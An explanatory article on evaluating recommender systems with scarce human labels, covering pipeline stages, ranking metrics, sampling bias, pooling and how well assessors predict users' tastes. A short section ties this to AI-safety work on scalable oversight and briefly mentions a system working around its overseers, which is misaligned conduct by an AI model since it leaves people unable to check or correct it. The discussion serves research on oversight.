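# Human evaluation of recommender systems with very large catalogues and opaque models

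## What is being judged when a recommender is evaluated?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a collection, called its catalogue, that is too large for anyone to browse. The YouTube homepage, the Facebook news feed and Netflix each use one. Pinterest, where people collect and share images, has more than half a billion users and hundreds of billions of items, according to *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

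The smallest unit a person can judge is a user-item pair, which is one user and one item. A recorded judgment of how well the item suits the user is a relevance label. A person labelling one item per second without a break would need more than three thousand years to label a hundred billion items for a single user. Human evaluation therefore covers only a tiny share of the pairs, and its results depend heavily on which pairs people see. How the system narrows the catalogue affects which pairs those are.

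### From the catalogue to the screen

When someone opens Explore, the page where Instagram suggests photos and videos, billions of posts could in principle appear. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) outlines four stages of recommendation. The first is moderation, in which the platform removes items that break its policies. The second is candidate generation, also called retrieval, a quick and rough search that leaves few enough items for a slower model to handle. Explore keeps at most 1,500, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026). YouTube narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands (Google, *Recommendation systems overview*). LinkedIn keeps tens of thousands of documents and has about 120 milliseconds to score them (*Connected Content Retriever*, 2026).

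A common tool for this search is a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the platform's data about the user into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each post. Training brings the two lists closer together when the user liked or saved the post. Since a post's numbers don't depend on the user, the platform can compute them in advance and look up the nearest ones when a user arrives. The drawback, according to an engineering article by Meta (2023), is that the model cannot use data about how a particular user has interacted with a particular post or its author, which is usually the most powerful kind of signal.

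Ranking follows. On Explore a light model cuts the 1,500 posts to 100, and a heavier one estimates, for each of the 100, how likely the user is to like it, save it, comment, watch to the end or press "Not Interested". A formula then turns the estimates into one score. In the 2023 version it looked like this:

$$\text{value} = w_{\text{click}}P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{like}}P(\text{like}) - w_{\text{see less}}P(\text{see less}) + \dots$$

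Suppose the weights are 1, 4 and 10. A post with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40. Another, with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.005, scores 0.55 and ranks higher, although it is less likely to be clicked. Engineers tune the weights, but every term is based on a prediction of something the user will do, so the score reflects predicted taps and swipes and doesn't measure whether the user will be glad of them.

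Recommenders use rules to assemble the final list. Explore's rules can drop potentially harmful posts or keep two posts by one author from appearing in a row. X lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors in its For You feed and, after picking the top posts, runs another filter for spam, violence and deleted material. The fifth item on a screen may therefore be there because of a rule, not because the model gave it the fifth-highest score.

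An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Impressions are the small part of the system's behaviour that is visible. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the ranking model at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, scores hundreds of candidates per request. Its engineers store the 200 highest-scoring unshown candidates from each session for reuse. Items lost at an earlier stage leave less trace, and *OneTrans-V2* (2026) points out that the final ranker can never recover them, even if it would have put them at the top. A rater who looks only at the finished list cannot notice such a loss.

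Some companies have begun to merge these stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Yandex Music in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two rounds of ranking, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. In a similar test at Shopee, an online marketplace, orders rose by 4.76% (*UniRec*, 2026). Other companies keep some of the separate stages. On the video app Kwai in Brazil, a generative model supplies the candidates behind 57% of impressions, and separate ranking and re-ranking stages still follow (*Multi-Decoder OneRec*, 2026). Even the Yandex model first proposes candidates and then orders them, so it still narrows the catalogue in steps, but within one network. The learned parts of both old and new designs are opaque, in that nobody can trace an individual score to reasons a person could check.

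The narrowing also favours items that are already popular. Past engagement predicts future engagement well, so a model can rely on it too heavily and underrate new items, which then get few impressions and little engagement. Gudmundsson and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer effect. It most affects the long tail, the many items that are each rarely shown or chosen, and about which a platform has the least evidence.

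### Scoring a list

Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* items that a rater has labelled good. If the top five items on someone's list are labelled good, bad, good, good, bad, precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.6. The order within the top five doesn't matter, so precision would still be 0.6 if the two bad items came first.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does take order into account. The rater gives each item a grade *g*, and the formula shrinks the grade as the item's position *i* goes down the list:

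$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Three items graded 2, 0 and 3, in that order, give 2/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.5. The best possible order (3, 2, 0) gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an nDCG of 0.82. If the system swaps its first and third items, nDCG rises to 0.94, while precision at 3 stays at 0.67 if any grade above zero counts as good. Some evaluators use $2^{g}-1$ instead of *g*, which gives top grades relatively more weight, so a reported nDCG means little unless the reader knows which version the evaluators used.

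"Best possible" here means best among the items somebody has labelled. This is a serious restriction with a large catalogue, because evaluators usually label only the items that at least one of the compared systems ranks near the top, a practice called pooling.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings, such as raters' ranking of several recommenders and a ranking of the same recommenders by clicks. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If raters rank four systems P, Q, R, S and the ranking by clicks is P, R, Q, S, the two disagree on one of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowered tau by a third of a point in this example, so tau varies a lot when only a handful of systems are compared.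 A swap at the bottom also lowers tau as much as a swap at the top, which is a drawback if the only question is which system to launch.

### Where evidence of quality comes from

The formulas work on whatever labels they get, and those can come from quite different places.

Logged behaviour measures what people did with the items the system showed them. The Pinterest search logs behind *InteractRank* (2025) record saves, long clicks, downloads, screenshots, hides and reports. Pinterest handles nearly a billion searches a day, so the engineers keep only a sample of the logs for training and testing. Logs are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, but they contain no reactions to items that were never shown. A click on a misleading thumbnail also counts the same as a click on something the user was glad to find.

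A recommender can be judged by whether users say the items they received suited them. Surveys collect this feedback directly, and Instagram collects a little of it through its "Interested" and "Not Interested" buttons. Users' own judgments come closest to what most people would mean by a good recommendation, but users have limited patience for giving them.

An external assessor rates items on behalf of a user they do not know, usually based on that user's history. The resulting label measures how well the assessor thinks the item suits the user. The advantage is that a platform can ask an assessor about items the user never saw.

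A live A/B test splits users at random between versions of a system and measures how much the change shifts their behaviour on average.

*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test on the homepage of the Chinese marketplace 1688, which ended on 9 October 2026. The value of goods sold was 3.4% higher than with the previous generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%). Tests on larger platforms detect far smaller effects. *OneShot* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on Instagram of 0.04% in sessions and 0.14% in watch time, differences that a panel of raters seems unlikely to detect.

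An A/B test can show a higher average even when some users get worse lists, and it does not identify the bad recommendations. It may also end too soon to show long-term effects. Bart Goethals warned that the usual measures, such as click-through rate, often reflect only short-term behaviour, in a talk included in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, Bauer, Said and Zangerle's report of a 2024 seminar. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe how Pinterest addresses this with a long-running holdout, a group of users who get no content created after the experiment began. Pinterest compares them with a group that does get new content, but it removes an equal amount of content at random from the second group's pool so that a larger choice cannot explain the difference.

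These kinds of evidence also do not reliably agree. Another speaker at the seminar, Jürgen Ziegler, noted that accuracy measured on data may correlate only weakly with the quality users perceive. A recommender can therefore do well on one kind of evidence and badly on another, even when both are measured correctly.

### What a human judgment is for

Teams pay for human labels with different jobs in mind, and labels collected for one job can be nearly useless for another.

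Often a team has two ranking models and only needs to know which is better so it can launch that one. A rater who marks every item a grade too low then does little damage if this affects both models equally, and the team can save effort by labelling only the items on which the two lists differ.

Estimating an error rate is more demanding because the number itself matters. Suppose a platform wants to know the prevalence of scam adverts, meaning the share of impressions that show one. A rater who is too quick to label adverts as scams inflates the estimate. The labelled impressions also have to represent the rest, so the platform needs to draw them at random rather than from user complaints. If raters find 3 scams in 1,000 random impressions, the estimate is 0.3%, or about three million scam impressions for every billion.

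Those raters have caught three scams, which is little use to anyone whose job is catching individual errors, however good the estimate. To catch more, raters need to review items that are likely to be errors, such as reported ones, but a sample chosen that way is a poor basis for estimating prevalence because it deliberately over-represents errors. Catching errors also requires faster verdicts. One that arrives next month can still be used in an estimate, but it is too late for the people who saw the advert.

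### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

The shortage of good human judgments is an old worry in AI safety too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five practical research problems, under the name scalable oversight. The designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but doing so often is impractical. The system then extrapolates badly from a few samples. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. It would help to ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but the robot may not be able to ask very often.

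The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) use the term for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give both definitions and say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

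The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* takes as its central case an AI whose actions a human could eventually understand individually, but which are too numerous for anyone to have time to understand them all. The overseer has to decide how long to spend on each action, and misses subtle faults that take longer to find. The essay also distinguishes having too few labels from getting labels too late. Recommenders fit this description well, because a person can often form some view of a single recommendation in a minute or so, but there are billions of recommendations.

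In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon (2019) argued that recommenders are a realistic setting for work on aligning advanced AI with human values. They reasoned that the supply of high-quality human feedback will plausibly limit how well anyone can do this, so researchers need ways to get more out of each label, such as active learning, in which the system helps select the examples that people label. Recommenders have millions of users and feedback of every quality, while much safety research at the time relied on toy grid worlds and simulated robots. They also involve goals such as getting fit or seeing more of one's friends, which are harder to specify than a score in a game. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the larger alignment problem, though Vendrov professed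 "very low confidence" that the essay's numbers meant anything.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was unpersuaded by the essay, which had opened by blaming recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. In the comments, he went through the four links given for these claims. Two led to news articles and one to a paper about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The last led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, which gave no particular reason to blame recommenders over, say, email. Shah argued that without a definite problem to fix, it is very uncertain whether any given change would help or hurt, though he did not claim that the harm was absent.

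Vendrov and Nixon conceded in a note of 18 October 2021 that the evidence of concrete harms is "quite weak and speculative", but added that their main argument does not strongly depend on it. They seem right about the argument, because recommenders can serve as a test bed if good labels are scarce and the system has to guess between them, and both conditions hold whether or not feeds radicalise anyone.

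A more serious objection from Shah was that most recommenders are better described as repeating what worked before, whereas the systems that worry alignment researchers pursue goals deliberately and make new plans in new situations. The reply was that a growing fraction of recommenders learn by reinforcement and can carry out novel sequences of actions, but he doubted this. If Shah is right, techniques for applying a few human labels to many decisions could still carry over from recommenders to more capable AI, but techniques for catching a system that works around its overseers would have to come from elsewhere.

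Companies already routinely extend human labels to unlabelled items. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), which draws on alignment research, describes how they adjust recommenders for values such as diversity or factual accuracy. People label examples, and engineers train a classifier on the labels and apply it to everything else. Shah had sketched how this could fail. In that scenario, a company collects as many considered judgments from users as it can afford and trains a model to predict them. The model then rates posts that encourage suicide highly because the examples included nothing like them.

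## How much of a large catalogue can human raters cover?

Whether a set of labels misses something important, as in Shah's scenario, depends first on how many labels people can produce. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, asked MovieLens users how much they wanted to watch films they had not yet rated on the site, which recommends films based on users' ratings. Participants saw a poster, a plot summary, the cast and a few other details, and took 20.3 seconds per film on average.

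The catalogue had 31,272 films, so one person would need about 176 hours to judge all of it for themselves, which is more than a month of full-time work. The dataset also had 200,727 users. Judging every film for every user would mean labelling 6.3 billion user-item pairs:

$$\frac{200{,}727 \times 31{,}272 \times 20.3 \text{ seconds}}{3{,}600 \times 2{,}000} \approx 17{,}700 \text{ working years of 2,000 hours}$$

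Even at one second per film, the job would take about 870 working years. Smucker and Chamani spent CAD 9,079.54 on participants, including some who dropped out, and collected 31,236 labels, which is about 29 cents per label. At that rate, the full set would cost CAD 1.8 billion. MovieLens is also far smaller than Pinterest.

Near-complete coverage is possible for a small part of a catalogue. For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) picked 1,411 users and 3,327 videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, favouring videos that many of these users had already watched. They then changed the app's recommendation rules so that the selected videos each user had not yet watched appeared in that user's feed. After 15 days they had data on 4,676,570 user-video pairs, 99.6% of the total. The rest were missing because some users had blocked certain video creators.

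The data records how long each person watched, so nobody had to answer questions. But the method fills people's feeds with videos the recommender would not have chosen for them, and few platforms would do that to everyone. Gao and colleagues also removed adverts, junk videos and spam beforehand, so the data cannot show how often a recommender picks them.

### Rare errors

Since raters can cover so little, an obvious approach is to label a random sample. This works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If a share *p* of impressions are failures, the chance that *n* random labels include at least one failure is

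$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one impression in 10,000 is a serious failure, a random sample of 1,000 labelled impressions has about a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the platform needs about 30,000 labels, which would take 169 hours at the MovieLens pace. It needs twice as many if raters recognise only half of the failures they see. A service with a billion impressions a day would have 100,000 such failures daily.

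A sample with no failures is weak evidence that a system is safe. Even if 3 in every 1,000 impressions were failures, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. Sampling suspicious items more heavily can reduce the number of labels needed, if someone knows which items are suspicious.

### Items the rater never sees

Raters who see only a list of recommendations can spot the bad items on it, but they can't tell whether the system left out better ones. Suppose a rater checks ten recommended films and finds them all decent. Precision at 10 is then 1, even if the catalogue contains 50 other films that the user would have liked far more. Recall, the share of all the good items that made it onto the list, would reflect this loss, but calculating it requires knowing how many good items there are in the whole catalogue.

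User complaints have the same gap, because people can report a scam advert they saw but not an advert for a suitable job that they never saw.

Random sampling is also a poor way to look for omissions. If a user would love 50 of the 31,272 MovieLens films, a random sample of 600 will include about one of them on average and has a 38% chance of including none. Labelling those 600 films would take the user almost three and a half hours. A search for omissions has to start from items that there is some reason to think the user would like, such as those that a different recommender ranks highly for the same user.

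### What missing labels do to a score

Most evaluations reuse old labels to avoid the expense of collecting new ones. The evaluator hides some of each user's past ratings or clicks, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks whether it ranks the hidden items highly. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, point out that ratings exist for only 0.182% of the possible user-film pairs in the MovieLens-32M dataset, and that evaluators usually treat an item without a label as a bad recommendation. So a recommender gets no credit for finding an excellent film the user has never heard of.

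In practice, labels are missing not at random, which means that the chance of a label depends on what the item is or on what the user thinks of it. Gao and colleagues describe two causes, popularity bias, which arises because systems show popular items more often, and positivity bias, which arises because people tend to choose things they expect to like. Missing labels would matter less if they were missing at random, because every recommender would then lose credit at roughly the same rate.

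Popularity bias can reverse a comparison between two recommenders. Suppose the logs contain a label for half of the popular films that a user would enjoy, but for only 2% of the obscure ones. Recommender P's top ten includes five films the user would enjoy, all of them popular. Recommender Q's top ten includes eight, all of them obscure. Their true precisions are 0.5 and 0.8, so Q is better. But on average, only 2.5 of P's good films and 0.16 of Q's have labels, so the measured precisions are 0.25 and 0.016, which makes P look about 16 times better.

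One remedy is to ask people to rate random items, so that neither popularity nor taste affects which items get labels. The Yahoo! dataset, which Gao and colleagues describe, has ratings from 5,400 users who each rated 10 items drawn at random from 1,000. Each user therefore rated only 1% of the items. If a recommender suggests ten of the 1,000 items to each user, only about one list in ten will contain any item that the user rated, so the results are noisy.

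Sparse data can change the result of an evaluation even when the sample is unbiased. Gao and colleagues used subsets of their nearly complete Kuaishou data to rank conversational recommenders, which ask users about their interests before suggesting anything. The ranking changed with how they chose the subset and, when they chose it at random, with its size. Filling the gaps with predicted values only partly solved the problem.

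### Shortcuts that sample the catalogue

Pereira, Said and Santos (2025), in *On the Reliability of Sampling Strategies in Offline Recommender Evaluation*, distinguish the bias that comes from what users saw from the bias that evaluators introduce by sampling items. Scoring every item in a large catalogue takes a lot of computing, so many researchers rank an item they know to be good against a small random set, often about 100 items, and calculate the usual measures on this short list.

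Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* shows that sampled metrics can make the best recommender score worst, a result they first published in 2020. Their example has 10,000 items and five tests, each with one known good item. It uses average precision, which for a single good item is 1 divided by the item's rank.

| Recommender | Rank of the good item in each test | Average precision, all items | Average precision, 99 random items |
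|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

Recommender C is the only one that ever puts the good item where a user would see it. It scores ten times as high as the others on the full catalogue but comes last on the sample.

This happens because sampling inflates the scores of middling ranks. An item in 100th place has 99 of the other 9,999 items above it. A random sample of 99 includes about one of those on average, but 37% of samples include none, which puts the item first. Recommender A's reward for 100th place therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.63 on average, while C's reward for second place can at most double, from 0.5 to 1.

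Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is a bias and doesn't average out. The longer version of *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* describes a test on real data. Krichene and Rendle hid the last film that each of 6,040 MovieLens users had rated and ranked it against 100 random films. The worst of three recommenders looked like the best on recall, nDCG and average precision. The uncorrected measures needed more than 1,000 random films, about a third of the catalogue, to put two of the three in the right order.

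It is possible to correct for the sampling. The simplest correction scales the rank back up. If an item comes in place $\tilde r$ against $m$ random items from a catalogue of $n$, its estimated true rank is

$$\hat r = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde r - 1)}{m}$$

With 99 random items from 10,000, first place on the sample gives an estimated rank of 1 and second place gives 102. No estimate falls in between, so the correction cannot distinguish the top item on the full list from the one in 50th place. A more elaborate correction ranked the two MovieLens recommenders correctly with fewer than 60 random films, but corrected scores vary more from sample to sample than uncorrected ones. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) offers further estimators and warns that even the best may be inaccurate for measures of the top few places.

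The random items are also too easy to beat. According to *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), a uniform sample contains few strong competitors when the catalogue is much larger than the sample. Sampling popular items gives stronger competition but still does not recover the good item's true rank. Likewise, a human rater will prefer a recommender's picks to random items from the catalogue almost every time, even if the recommender is mediocre.

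### Pooling

Pooling instead focuses raters' labels on strong competitors. The method came to recommender evaluation from search engine research, where people also had too many documents to judge.

1. The evaluators recruit users and obtain their histories.
2. They run several different recommenders for each user and take the top of each list, down to a fixed depth.
3. They merge these items into one pool per user and remove duplicates.
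4. Each user labels everything in their pool.
5. The evaluators score every recommender with these labels and usually count any item without a label as bad.

Suppose three recommenders have the top-three lists (a, b, c), (b, c, d) and (a, d, e). The pool has five distinct items, so five labels are enough to judge all nine places. If the user loves item e, evaluators also learn from the pool that the first two recommenders left out something good, which they would not have learned by having a rater look only at those two lists.

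Smucker and Chamani used pooling to build their collection. They put a banner on the MovieLens site in late 2023, and 360 people signed up. Many dropped out or failed the screening. Smucker and Chamani also removed people who seemed to have had no earlier MovieLens profile, since they might have joined just for the payment, which left 51 participants. For each participant, 22 algorithms produced ranked lists of films that the person had not rated. The algorithms ranged from recommending the films with the most ratings to neural networks.

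Participants labelled the films in two rounds. The first covered at least the top 10 places in each list and the second at least the top 50. The top 50 places of the 22 lists could have held 1,100 different films, but the lists overlapped, so each participant supplied about 612 labels. Smucker and Chamani also mixed in films that participants had already rated, to check that they answered consistently and weren't clicking at random.

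Smucker and Chamani then scored the 22 algorithms for the same 51 people in two ways, once using ratings randomly hidden from the participants' histories and once using the new pooled labels. In both cases, a film counted as good if the participant gave it 4 stars or more, or predicted they would if they hadn't seen it. Popular, which recommends the films with the most ratings, fell from rank 11 with the hidden ratings to rank 19 with the pooled labels. When they gave extra credit for less familiar films that people wanted to watch, Popular came last.

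This is good evidence that hidden ratings favour popular films, because the people and the definition of a good film stayed the same. The other algorithms moved much less, by 2.2 places on average, and the top four kept their order. A team that only wanted to choose the best of these 22 algorithms would have made the same choice using the hidden ratings.

The time needed to label a pool depends on the number of users, the number of recommenders and the pool's depth, and hardly at all on catalogue size. A thousand users labelling at the same rate would need about 3,450 hours, which is less than two working years. The 31,236 labels from the 51 participants cover only 2% of the possible user-film pairs, but are concentrated on films that some recommender might show. In a larger catalogue, a pool of the same size would probably include a smaller share of the good items.

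Pooling is harder for recommenders than for search. Otero and Parapar note that in search, a document's relevance to a query is the same for all users, so one label works for everyone. A label for how much one person wants to see a film cannot simply be reused for another person.

Researchers can instead collect a few labels for each of many users. In *ML-1M++*, Umemoto (2022) pooled the top three films from each of eight recommenders for 6,040 MovieLens users, which gave about 14.5 films per user. The users could not be contacted, so paid crowd workers judged from each user's history which films that person was likely to watch.

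The original test had one known good film per user, and 70% of comparisons between two recommenders for a user were ties. With the pooled labels, ties fell to 13% under a strict rule for combining the workers' answers and to 3% under a lenient one. The ranking of the eight recommenders changed little. Its Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.93 under the strict rule and 0.79 under the lenient one. Here, too, the extra labels helped more with telling individual lists apart than with choosing the best recommender.

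### How far logged and pooled labels disagree

Other comparisons found much larger disagreements. In *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how complete logged and pooled labels are, as background to testing a language-model judge. They used Judged@100, the share of a system's top 100 items that carry a relevance label. For the logged labels, they trained each recommender on the oldest 80% of users' ratings and tested it on the newest 20%. For the pooled labels, they used Smucker and Chamani's collection.

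For seven recommenders of the kinds that had contributed to the pool, average Judged@100 was 0.08 with logged labels and 0.60 with pooled ones. With logged labels, about 92 of the 100 films on a typical list counted as bad because nobody had rated them. With pooled labels, about 40 still had no label. One likely reason is that the pool was only guaranteed to include the top 50 films from each list.

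The two sets of labels ranked the recommenders very differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.33. Researchers often require at least 0.90 before they accept that two sets of human labels give the same ranking. A tau of 0.90 means that about one pair of systems in 20 changes order, while 0.33 means that about one pair in three does, compared with half if the rankings were unrelated.

Some of that disagreement may come from the pooled labels. Penha and colleagues also tested recommenders that had not contributed to the pool, and for two of these, about 10 or fewer of the top 100 films had a pooled label. The two teams also hid ratings differently. Smucker and Chamani hid them at random, while Penha and colleagues hid the most recent ones. The figure of 0.33 therefore shows that the choice of labels can matter a great deal, but not how much of the error comes from the logs.

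In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ran a broader test, training 45 recommendation models in 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for Kuaishou. They ranked the configurations using ordinary logged data, then again using much denser labels from Smucker and Chamani's pool for films and Gao and colleagues' nearly complete data for videos. They also varied the design of the logged test to see whether any version produced a ranking close to the one from the denser labels.

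For films, model rankings from logged data agreed only weakly with those from the dense labels. The highest tau for any logged design was 0.29 when models were judged on putting films that people were very interested in among the top 10, and 0.43 for the top 100. The model that did best on the dense labels came 40th in the logged test that agreed best with the top-10 ranking. Logged data was therefore especially poor at identifying what belongs at the very top of a list, which is the part that users see.

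For Kuaishou, the logged ranking was closer to the reverse of the dense one, with a negative tau for every design (−0.17 to −0.59). The set-up may explain much of this. Some of the models expect star ratings, but Parajuli and colleagues gave them the share of each video that a user watched. They also could not split the Kuaishou data by time. They mention both as possible causes but did not test them separately, so it would be rash to conclude that logs from other video apps would also tend to reverse the ranking.

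Parajuli and colleagues also used the dense labels to test an objection to Krichene and Rendle, who had treated the score on the full catalogue as the truth. If the logged labels are biased, sampling might happen to cancel some of the bias and give a better answer. For the top 100 films, ranking the full catalogue gave the tau of 0.43, a uniform sample of 1,000 gave 0.36, and a sample weighted towards popular films gave 0.18. For the top 10, the popularity-weighted sample was slightly ahead, with 0.29 against 0.26 for the full catalogue, but the margins of error overlap heavily, so the results still mostly support the advice to avoid sampling.

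### What a pool leaves out

The people who label a pool may be unusual. Smucker and Chamani's 51 participants had rated an average of 1,425 films each and had been on MovieLens for an estimated average of 7.8 years. A random group of 10,000 MovieLens users averaged 191 films and less than one year. Smucker and Chamani also ranked the algorithms using each group's ordinary hidden ratings. The tau between the two groups' rankings was up to 0.79, and most of the differences were among the weaker algorithms.

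They argue that this is probably an advantage, since many of the random users rated some films and then did not become regular users, while the participants probably rely on recommendations. That is reasonable for studying how well a film site serves its regular users. The collection is much less suitable for studying how a recommender performs for newcomers, for whom it has the least data.

A pool also favours the recommenders that helped to build it. Penha and colleagues tested seven outside recommenders and found an average Judged@100 of 0.45. Two that use nearest-neighbour methods, as many of the pooled algorithms did, reached 0.80. DGCF, which is built on a graph of users and items, reached only 0.07, so if evaluators count unlabelled films as bad, its precision at 100 cannot exceed 0.07, however good its recommendations are. The bias is likely to be greatest against new designs, which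 are often what a team most wants to evaluate.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking Judged@k before they trust a score, and by asking for extra labels when one system's coverage is much lower than another's. Getting extra labels is feasible for a company that can contact its raters again, but harder for outside researchers who download a finished collection.

Some items could not enter the pool because Smucker and Chamani removed them before running the algorithms. They excluded films with fewer than 10 ratings, television series, adult titles and films they could not match to a database. This cut the catalogue from 87,585 items to 31,272 and removed most of the long tail, although the number of ratings fell by less than 1%. They acknowledge this and recommend that future collections start from the full dataset and take lists from many research groups. Even then, the pool would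 miss any good item that no recommender lists.

The scoring rule can discard information too. In the measure that Smucker and Chamani recommend, a film a participant marked "Not interested" counts the same as an unlabelled film. This is acceptable for finding the system with the most appealing list, but it hides the difference between a recommendation the participant rejected and one that nobody checked. Researchers who care about bad recommendations can use the collection's separate set of labels for films that participants did not want to watch and expected to rate at 2 stars or less.

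Finally, the labels are all collected at one time, so Penha and colleagues describe pooled collections as "frozen in time". A film released after the participants finished has no label, and a recommender gets no credit for suggesting it. This is less of a problem for films than for short-video apps, where the catalogue and people's interests can change within weeks and evaluators would have to keep building new pools. Repeating Smucker and Chamani's study every month would cost about CAD 109,000 a year in payments to participants, and each round would provide labels from about 50 people.

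## Can a rater judge what another person would want?

A platform that cannot keep recruiting its own users can pay external assessors instead. Umemoto's crowd workers guessed what MovieLens users would want, but nobody could ask those users whether the guesses were right. In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) recruited both users and assessors, so they could check the assessors' guesses with the users.

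### Sixteen users and nineteen assessors

Lu and colleagues asked 16 users to each pick 15 films they had watched, rate them from 1 to 5 and write a sentence explaining each rating. They gave ten of each user's ratings to six recommenders, one of which picked films at random, and pooled the top three films from each. The users read about the pooled films and said how much they liked each one, which gave labels for 284 user-film pairs. Then 19 other people each assessed three of the users. For each user, they read the ratings and explanations, wrote down what they thought the user's taste was, and guessed the user's label for each pooled film. About three assessors guessed each label.

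Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree with one another beyond what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters who labelled the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole study. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labelling. When judging whether a user would like a film (rate it 4 or 5), two assessors disagreed 32.2% of the time. Randomly paired labels would disagree about 50% of the time, so alpha would be roughly 1 − 0.322/0.5 = 0.36. On the full five-point scale, Lu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.425.

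They call this agreement moderate. A standard guideline, cited in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), requires more than 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Subjective tasks often fall short of that because people have different tastes. Differences in taste only partly excuse the shortfall here, because all the assessors of a user were trying to guess the same answer.

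An assessor's label matched the user's own label exactly in 32.9% of cases and came within one point in 77.8%. Marking every film 3 would have come within one point 76.2% of the time, because most of the users' ratings were near the middle of the scale. The assessors correctly predicted whether the user would like the film 62% of the time, compared with about 50% if their labels were shuffled at random.

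The assessors did know something about the users' tastes, though. Their labels had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' own, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two sets of labels rise and fall together perfectly. Labelling every film 3 would not help to tell good films from bad.

Assessors made larger errors on films the user disliked, mostly by guessing too high. Users gave 27% of the films a 1 or a 2, while assessors gave those labels to only 19%. A platform that used these assessors to estimate how often its recommendations are unwelcome would underestimate the rate by almost a third.

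### Why weak labels can still rank recommenders

Lu and colleagues then used the labels to score the six recommenders by nDCG. The assessors' labels ranked the recommenders in the same order as the users' own labels. The researchers randomly resampled the data many times to test how stable this agreement was, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.77. Ratings held back from each user's history gave a tau of only 0.28.

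Poor labels can give a good ranking because independent errors average out. The root-mean-square error, which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, was 1.24 points for a single assessor's label. If the errors are independent and each system has *n* labels, the standard error of the difference between two systems' average labels is about

$$1.24\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The uncertainty is 0.25 points with about 48 labels per system, as in this study, and 0.055 points with 1,000. A thousand labels per system are enough to detect a 0.15-point difference between systems, even though any one label could easily be wrong by a whole point.

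Errors that raters share do not average out, and they distort the ranking if they favour one system. Suppose all raters overrate famous films by 0.4 points. Recommender P suggests obscure films that users would give 3.5 on average, and Q suggests famous ones they would give 3.3. The raters' averages will be 3.5 for P and 3.7 for Q, so Q will wrongly rank first. Hiring more raters will make this result look more certain without correcting it.

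There are signs of shared error in the study. The assessors' labels correlated more strongly with one another (0.42) than with the users' labels (0.36). If the assessors are interchangeable, the correlation between the average of *k* assessors and the user is

$$r_k = \frac{0.36\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.42(k-1)}}$$

This gives about 0.45 for three assessors and levels off at about 0.55 as more are added, either because all the assessors misread the user in the same way or because 15 ratings don't reveal enough about anyone's taste. In practice, averaging three assessors raised exact matches only from 32.9% to about 36%.

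Averaging several raters' answers helps to produce a stable score. Müller and colleagues had 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and answer 18 questions from the point of view of the person seeking a film. On how accurate the recommendations were, a single worker's answer had a reliability of 0.30, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from real differences between conversations. Averaging the answers of about five workers raised this to 0.69. On how human the recommender seemed, averaging raised reliability from 0.12 to 0.41.

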